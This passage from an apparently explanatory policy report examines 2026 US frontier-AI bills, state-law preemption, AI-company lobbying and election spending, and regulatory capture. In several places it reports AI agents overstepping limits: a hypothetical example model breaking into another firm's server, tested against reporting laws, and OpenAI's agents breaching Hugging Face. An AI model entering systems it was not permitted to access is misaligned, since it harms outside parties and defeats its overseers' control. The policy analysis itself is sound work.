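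Other clauses favour the industry. If a company shares information with CAISI under its general duties, the draft would stop governments from using that information to regulate the activity concerned, though the audit and reporting sections have their own enforcement rules. Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct and someone had died or been seriously injured. That would make auditors easier to recruit but remove one of their main reasons to be careful. The draft also contains no general power to stop a dangerous release.

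### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group immediately objected to the plan for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic asked for independent testing, a way to block or deter unsafe releases, and much narrower preemption of state law.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would receive incident reports, and the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or deployment in an emergency. The sponsors also narrowed the bill's preemption of state law.

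The changes closely match what Anthropic requested in June, but others had asked for the same things. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* attributes the changes to seven weeks of comments from many groups, and the supporters it quotes include researchers and advocates who had criticised the first draft. None of them works for a frontier developer. Anthropic may have helped, and its support for state authority may have been more persuasive because it came from a company that would have to obey the laws, but there is no sign that its role was decisive.

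Anthropic was also dissatisfied with the result and drafted its own version, which later leaked. OpenAI gave more of its support to the separate Senate Commerce Committee talks.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill on September 29, the day six companies signed the Accord. Warner wanted the government to have access to frontier models 45 days before release, compared with a maximum of 30 days in Trump's June order. OpenAI's blueprint had called for mandatory government testing before release, so a rule roughly like Warner's should have suited the company, depending on the details.

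### The stronger bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills that were competing by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it. California Democrat Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman asked for something like this in 2023 but argued against it in June 2026. Hassabis's standards body would eventually issue a similar licence. FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on independent verification organisations, rather than the government, to do the testing.

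The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. The sponsors released an outline on November 19, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as release. It would also require models to meet federal standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

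The act would also let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This resembles Amodei's call in September for limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and OpenAI's request that month for shared rules on when to slow down. The timing is consistent with the companies having influenced the bill, and a member of Congress would find it much easier to propose such a limit once the heads of the leading companies had called for one. That may be the companies' biggest contribution to the 2026 bills. But they weren't the only ones to suggest pacing. More than a thousand of their employees had raised the subject in July, and Casar and Sanders had proposed pausing the most dangerous research.

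The rest of the act goes beyond the companies' main proposals. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's blueprint proposed government tests before internal use, or proposed that Congress create special liability for when a model attacks a third party. The closest public request from within the industry came from Hugging Face's chief executive, whose company had been the victim.

Lehane promised to support imperfect bills in September, before the SAFE AI Act existed, so the act is a fair test of that promise. The act also has a practical weakness, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The current Congress ends on January 3, and any bills it hasn't passed by then will expire.

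### Who may regulate while Congress decides

Preemption has been the most bitterly disputed issue. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which displaces those rules. Companies that operate nationally usually want a ceiling, because otherwise they would have to follow several sets of definitions and deadlines, and the strictest state's rules could in effect apply nationwide.

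In 2025 some Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation without introducing federal rules instead. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium so that states had to comply to get money from a federal broadband programme. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic's opposition alone can't explain that margin, since governors and attorneys general from both parties also objected.

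The House's June draft proposed a shorter version, which would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate what happens after a model is deployed and enforce laws of general application. DLA Piper thinks the wording could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

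The draft would presumably have displaced state laws on enactment, since it gives no later start date, but companies would have had a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and CAISI would have had six months to set up incident reporting. The federal duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, so the public would have had at most two years of audits in return for three years without state rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but considers it "net-negative as written" because of how much state law it would displace.

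OpenAI and Anthropic set different conditions for replacing state laws with federal ones. OpenAI wants states to converge on common rules that Congress then turns into a national standard. Lehane adds that harmonising the rules "does not mean freezing requirements in place", and that states should keep legislating until Congress acts. Anthropic says Congress should not override state laws unless it first enacts a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, notes that Trump wanted Congress to override state rules, so Anthropic was disagreeing with a president whose support it needed.

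If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law and displaced the states' versions, the result would be close to OpenAI's reverse federalism, although OpenAI would still want federal testing. It would not meet Anthropic's condition, because SB 53 doesn't require independent evaluation or give anyone the power to block a release. Anthropic would also keep any displacement of state law narrow. Under its proposal, courts would resolve doubts in favour of the states, and obeying the federal law would not protect a company from state lawsuits.

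Anthropic's leaked bill was hard to reconcile with this because it would have overridden much state law, though the company has since promised to rewrite that part. A company's published conditions are better evidence of what it wants if they also appear in the bills it drafts.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but mostly left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. One evaluation group praised the bill but wanted to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. None of the three bills from late 2026 would override stronger state laws.

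This outcome is close to a defeat for the wider industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that technology companies had lost the preemption fight in the Senate and in Connecticut. The outcome is closer to Anthropic's published position than to OpenAI's, but safety groups, state officials and many members of Congress also held Anthropic's position.

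### The example model's break-in under these laws

The company behind the example model has $2 billion in revenue, well above the thresholds in the American laws. It trained the model with 10^26 operations, but California's law covers only models that used more than that. A little fine-tuning after March 1 would put the model over the threshold, because the law also counts later training. In this example, the company does some fine-tuning after that date, and the New York and Illinois laws are already in force.

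Like Anthropic's framework, California law would not require a report on the April break-in, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. The company would have to send the state a summary of any assessment it had made of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The state might learn in the spring that the company was using a powerful new model, but the summary would not have to mention the break-in.

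New York's 72-hour deadline would make no difference, because the amended law adopted much the same definition as California's. The definition that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader, and covered a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Entering another firm's server would probably have qualified, and the company would have had 72 hours to report it.

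Illinois's annual audit might reveal the break-in if the company had recorded it, though perhaps many months later. California's new framework for assessors would help only if the company volunteered for an assessment.

The European Commission would learn about the model sooner, because a developer that intends to sell a model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The example company would have crossed that threshold well before the end of training, so the Commission should have heard about the model before March 1. It is less clear whether the company would have to report the break-in. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but regulators might not consider this one serious, because it harmed nobody.

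The federal draft from June would have handled the break-in better than any enacted American law. It counts any loss of control, or any failure of a model's safeguards, as a critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, unlike the state laws, the draft does not require anyone to have been harmed, though it also leaves out deception. Dropping the harm requirement would have fixed the most obvious gap in the state laws, which the draft threatened to displace. The company would have had 15 days to report the break-in to CAISI.

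None of these rules would require the company to notify the firm whose server the model entered. OpenAI says it has asked California to impose such a duty and now wants Congress to impose one. This is the most specific new duty the company has requested since the Hugging Face breach, and neither of the two audit laws OpenAI endorsed that day covers it. If legislators adopt the duty as OpenAI described it, the company will have a much stronger claim to have influenced the law than it has on audits.

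### A shared cause

Companies and legislators were also reacting to the same events. Bullock describes a remarkable change in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had earlier dismissed the national security risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Obernolte and Trahan all published their proposals within ten weeks of that announcement. Shared concern about Mythos could explain why the proposals are similar.

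The summer's incidents had a similar effect. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Work on the bill had taken seven weeks, so the breach can't explain most of the text, but it gave people a reason to support the bill. One of the advocates quoted by Trahan's office mentions the incident by name. In an August statement archived by Capitol Releases, Trahan said that "Congress needs to act before the next major incident". OpenAI asked for the duty to notify victims only after its own agents had broken into another company. Without the breach, it probably would not have asked, and legislators would have had less reason to listen.

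Events explain the new interest in strict rules better than company proposals do, but not why legislators removed particular clauses in 2024 and 2025. No comparable incident had occurred by then, and companies and trade groups were objecting to the bills. The changes that matched industry requests in those years mostly weakened the bills.

Part of the reason is that weakening a bill takes less agreement than passing one. Anthropic had to persuade one state senator to amend SB 1047, and opponents of the RAISE Act could concentrate on one governor. A new federal duty needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature. A company could therefore lobby as hard and as sincerely for its own proposals as against bills it opposes, and still have much more success with its objections.

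## Whether the companies are serving themselves

A company can sincerely believe in a safety rule and still profit from it. Critics of the AI companies suspect *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it should restrain. In the classic account, from 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that a favourable rule is worth a lot to each firm in an industry but costs each member of the public only a little, so the firms follow the details and most other people don't.

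### What a company can gain from strict rules

Strict rules can raise costs for competitors. In 2009 Philip Morris, which sold Marlboro, the leading American cigarette brand, supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win over Marlboro smokers. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, suspects AI companies of seeking a similar advantage. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," he said, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

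Rules can also protect a company in court. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that has passed the FDA's strictest review. An AI company whose model had passed a federal test might hope for similar protection. The published plans of OpenAI and Anthropic do not ask for blanket immunity. But Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) accuses Meta of trying to get immunity from child-safety and privacy claims written into a Senate bill on children's online safety.

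A warning that a model is dangerous can also advertise its abilities, since a model that could help attack a power grid can presumably also fix a company's software.

### Expertise, agenda, money and jobs

A company can capture an agency without bribing it, because an agency that cannot test a model without the developer's help will tend to see the risks as the developer does. OpenAI's plan to have developers help CAISI design its measurements carries a risk of this kind of capture.

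Companies can also influence which problems officials work on. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and fewer mentioned direct advocacy. The companies' proposals since then have focused on catastrophes, such as biological attacks and loss of control. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists other public concerns, including lost jobs, privacy, environmental damage and election disinformation. The companies may be right that catastrophes matter most, but they benefit if lawmakers have little time left for these other concerns.

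Access to the White House also helps the companies. Issue One notes that Zuckerberg, Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council. Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, according to the Brennan Center. Money can also influence the people who do the testing, as it may at FINRA.

Jobs at AI companies influence officials more slowly. An official who hopes to join a company has a reason not to offend it, and one who used to work there may share its outlook without noticing. But excluding such people has a drawback, as CAISI's trouble keeping a director shows.

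### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter.

| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | $7.7–9.4 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |

The 2025 totals for Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia are Bloomberg's, as given in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 total combines Issue One's figure for the first nine months (2025) with the fourth-quarter figure from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The remaining 2026 figures are sums of quarterly amounts from Axios, Issue One, Fortune (2026) and Tech Oversight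 (2026).

Alphabet's 2026 figure is a range because Axios and Issue One give different figures for the second quarter. They may be counting different subsidiaries, or one may be adding fees paid to outside lobbying firms. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own total should already include those fees, so adding them would count the same money twice.

Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more than in the second, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent another $5.9 million.

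Anthropic, the smaller company most associated with asking for regulation, now spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, but it spent barely a quarter as much as Meta in the first half of the year. These totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for. In the second quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and military procurement. OpenAI's list included copyright and cloud computing, and Meta's included children's safety and energy. A lobbyist seeking a stricter safety standard could file the same description as one seeking a weaker standard.

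### Election money on both sides

The 2026 election records do not support the claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, made that claim to the Project On Government Oversight.

Most of the election money went through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which favours lighter regulation, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI. Public First, a network that wants tighter rules, followed some months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million.

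By November 11, groups favouring lighter regulation had spent $36.0 million for or against candidates, and groups favouring stronger regulation had spent $26.8 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*. The groups favouring lighter regulation also gave $47.0 million to other political committees. Leading the Future probably moved some of that money to its own spending arms, so adding the $47.0 million to the $36.0 million could count some of it twice.

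Donors gave much more than the groups spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups before the election. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash in late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, reports that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

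The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Groups favouring stronger regulation spent $15.0 million to support him, and their opponents spent $8.2 million against him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. He told The Intercept that the spending had at least "served to elevate the issue of AI".

After that, the groups were more careful. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. This inflates their success rates, because safe candidates usually win. In South Carolina, the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham lost despite nearly $4.1 million in AI money, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). In Colorado, the Public First network spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, who lost.

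Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That overstates what voters decided, since few were voting on AI regulation, and Public First also backed some losing candidates. But the industry's losses should reassure legislators who feared that sponsoring an AI bill would end their careers. Such fear can influence a legislature even if the industry's spending never changes an election result.

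### Whether the spending matches the policies

OpenAI's record is the hardest to reconcile with its stated policy. The company says states should keep passing AI laws until Congress acts. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them. The group's network paid for the campaign against Bores.

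The donors and the company are legally separate, and Brockman may disagree with his colleagues. Still, he signed the Accord on OpenAI's behalf. A state legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill would probably give more weight to $8.2 million of hostile spending than to a blog post by Lehane.

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint before. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate to require licences for AI, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.

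Anthropic's political money mostly supports what the company says it wants. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in the Public First network, and barred the use of its money on elections. The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because donations for other purposes let a group spend more of its remaining money on elections. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee backing Bores, according to Earle. Either that money came from other donors or Anthropic's restriction did not cover everything it gave.

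Anthropic's lobbying on chips is consistent with its policy and good for its business. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the company lobbied on export controls and the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Amodei argues that keeping advanced chips from China would give democracies more time to make AI safe. It would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. The lobbying doesn't show which reason matters more. The leaked draft bill's treatment of state law is a clearer mismatch.

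Meta's political spending conflicts less with its public position because it never asked for strict regulation. The Brennan Center reports that in 2025 Meta pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two political groups of its own, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere. In 2026 it signed the Accord, accepting only that binding rules might eventually make sense.

### Smaller rivals and open models

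The largest companies' thresholds would be a poor way to burden small competitors, because most start-ups would have no new duties. Anthropic's framework would clearly cover five American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It might also cover Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, depending on how much computing they used for their largest models.

The cost of outside reviews would also be modest for a company just above the threshold. At the pace of METR's work at Anthropic, reviewing two reports a year on four risks would take about four and a half full-time evaluators. At $500,000 each, they would cost about $2.3 million a year. If the company spent three times as much on its own staff's work preparing the reports, the total would be about $9 million.

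That would be 0.45% of the revenue of the company that makes the example model, 1.8% for a company with $500 million in revenue, and about 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The burden is much heavier for smaller companies, as critics say, but even those companies could afford it. Renting the chips to train the example model would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the reports would add less than 7% to that.

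Delay could hurt a small company more than paperwork could. A start-up with enough cash for a year would use up a quarter of it waiting 90 days for permission to sell its only model, while a large company could keep earning money from its existing products. This criticism applies more to Hassabis's standards body than to Anthropic's framework, because the standards body has no exemption for small companies and could eventually block sales. A law could reduce the harm by setting a firm deadline for the test, preferably without the automatic permission in OpenAI's plan.

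Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* expects certification to be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for the three largest labs, which already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government. Open models also face a technical problem, because Anthropic's framework assesses whether a model is dangerous with its safeguards active. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the safeguards away, so an honest evaluator might have to judge an open model without them. A closed model could then pass more easily than an equally capable open one.

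A rule restricting open models that lack reliable safeguards would favour Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed. The rule might still be justified, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen would be dangerous without such safeguards, whoever profited from saying so. But an evaluator should have to show that the open model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Otherwise the rule could suppress open models for risks that exist without them.

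### Anthropic's warnings and its share offering

Anthropic published its essay on recursive self-improvement in early June, about a week after it confidentially filed to go public. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that some observers saw the essay as an attempt to stir up hype.

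Gary Marcus made the accusation most directly, saying that Anthropic wanted "people to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take". Outlook Business, which reported the remark, says he tied the essay to the expected share offering. A company risks little by proposing a conditional pause if it doubts that the conditions will ever be met. Nolan points out that in February Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop alone.

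David Sacks objected in June that Anthropic compared AI to nuclear weapons and then raced ahead with developing it. He had earlier accused the company of a "regulatory capture agenda" meant to slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, was more sympathetic. He thought the pause proposal was less far-fetched than it would have seemed not long before, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all moved toward stronger reviews of models.

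The timing is suggestive but proves little, since Amodei was already warning the Senate about AI-assisted biological attacks in 2023. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of its offering papers, is better evidence. It appeared on October 26 and tells investors that the rules the company advocates "would apply to us and could increase our compliance burdens" (quoted in Lansing (2026), *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). It adds that such rules could slow Anthropic's growth and affect when it releases models.

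This evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies list every plausible risk in these filings because investors can sue over important omissions, and many of those risks never happen. The passage shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought strict rules were possible and could be costly, but not that its executives would welcome the cost.

The delays Anthropic announced five weeks later are harder to dismiss, because a company that only wanted to excite investors would not normally tell them it was delaying the training of its next model. Amodei also wants a longer, compulsory wait before companies use new models in development. That rule would bind Anthropic too, and the company would lose a good deal because it uses AI heavily in its own research. Marcus was therefore at least partly wrong to say that Anthropic did not plan to take that option, though the company has taken only a small part of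 it.

Lansing thinks Anthropic wants regulation but does not want anyone else to write it. Lansing has a fair point about the leaked bill, which the company promoted privately. Lansing also cites Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047, but this example is less convincing because the company came round to the bill after legislators amended it.

Anthropic's executives may fear the dangers they describe and also know that a reputation for caution attracts staff and customers. Checking whether their proposals would restrain the company matters more than guessing their motives.

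### When self-interested advice is sound

DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, publicly backed international limits on them in 1986. It was developing substitutes and could expect to sell them. The Montreal Protocol, signed the next year, still worked, and the ozone layer is recovering. Governments were right to accept DuPont's support because they had independent scientific evidence that the chemicals were harmful.

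Officials often lack such evidence about AI. Only the developers know how their agents behave inside the company, what their unreleased models can do and which alarms their staff ignored. A regulator that refused to talk to them would be independent but would lack this information. Regulators need to get it from the companies and have a way to check it, which is why METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private estimates was useful.

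The companies also check one another to some extent. Anthropic, for example, was sceptical of the Senate talks that OpenAI backed. Stigler's account best fits a united industry, but White describes AI companies as split over how they want to be regulated.

Rivalry between the companies cannot expose a bias they share. None of the plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis published in June and July clearly let a government stop a company from using a new model to build the next one. OpenAI and Amodei began to address this in their autumn proposals, after the summer's incidents had made the omission hard to defend.

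### Remedies that others have tried

Publishing records of meetings would help show who influenced a rule. Since 2014, European commissioners and their senior staff have had to disclose their meetings with lobbyists. In the United States, the White House office that reviews draft regulations lists the outsiders it meets about each one. The secret testing framework under the June order is not a regulation, so that list does not include the companies' meetings about it. A list of meetings reveals little about what people said, but it would show whether open-model developers and safety groups got a meeting.

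Pooled funding lets an industry pay for research without choosing the researchers. The Health Effects Institute has studied air pollution since 1980 with pooled money from carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies linking fine particles to early deaths. Industry groups had disputed the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. Anthropic's framework suggests a common fund for evaluators, and the institute's history indicates that such a fund could produce findings its funders dislike. Partial government funding would help, because no company could then threaten to close the fund by leaving.

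Cooling-off periods stop officials from moving straight to the firms they supervise. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have recently overseen. A similar rule for CAISI's testers would give them less reason to write lenient reports in the hope of being hired by the companies they test. However, few people can do this work, and a long wait might deter the best of them from joining the government. One year with decent pay seems better than the five years that Canada imposes on former senior officials who want to lobby.

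Outsiders can also have seats where decisions are made. The FDA's advisory committees on drugs usually include a consumer representative who can vote and an industry representative who cannot. Europe involved far more outsiders in drafting its code of practice for AI. But a few voting members with paid staff would probably have more influence than hundreds of people submitting comments, because the members could read the companies' evidence and ask for more.

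None of these measures would limit election spending. Campaign Legal Center wants stricter disclosure rules and better enforcement of the rule that super PACs must be independent of candidates. It also wants to overturn the legal framework allowing unlimited spending, which would take a new Supreme Court ruling or a constitutional amendment. Disclosure is the realistic part for now, and it would let voters see before the election who had paid for an advertisement, even if the money passed through a new company in Delaware.
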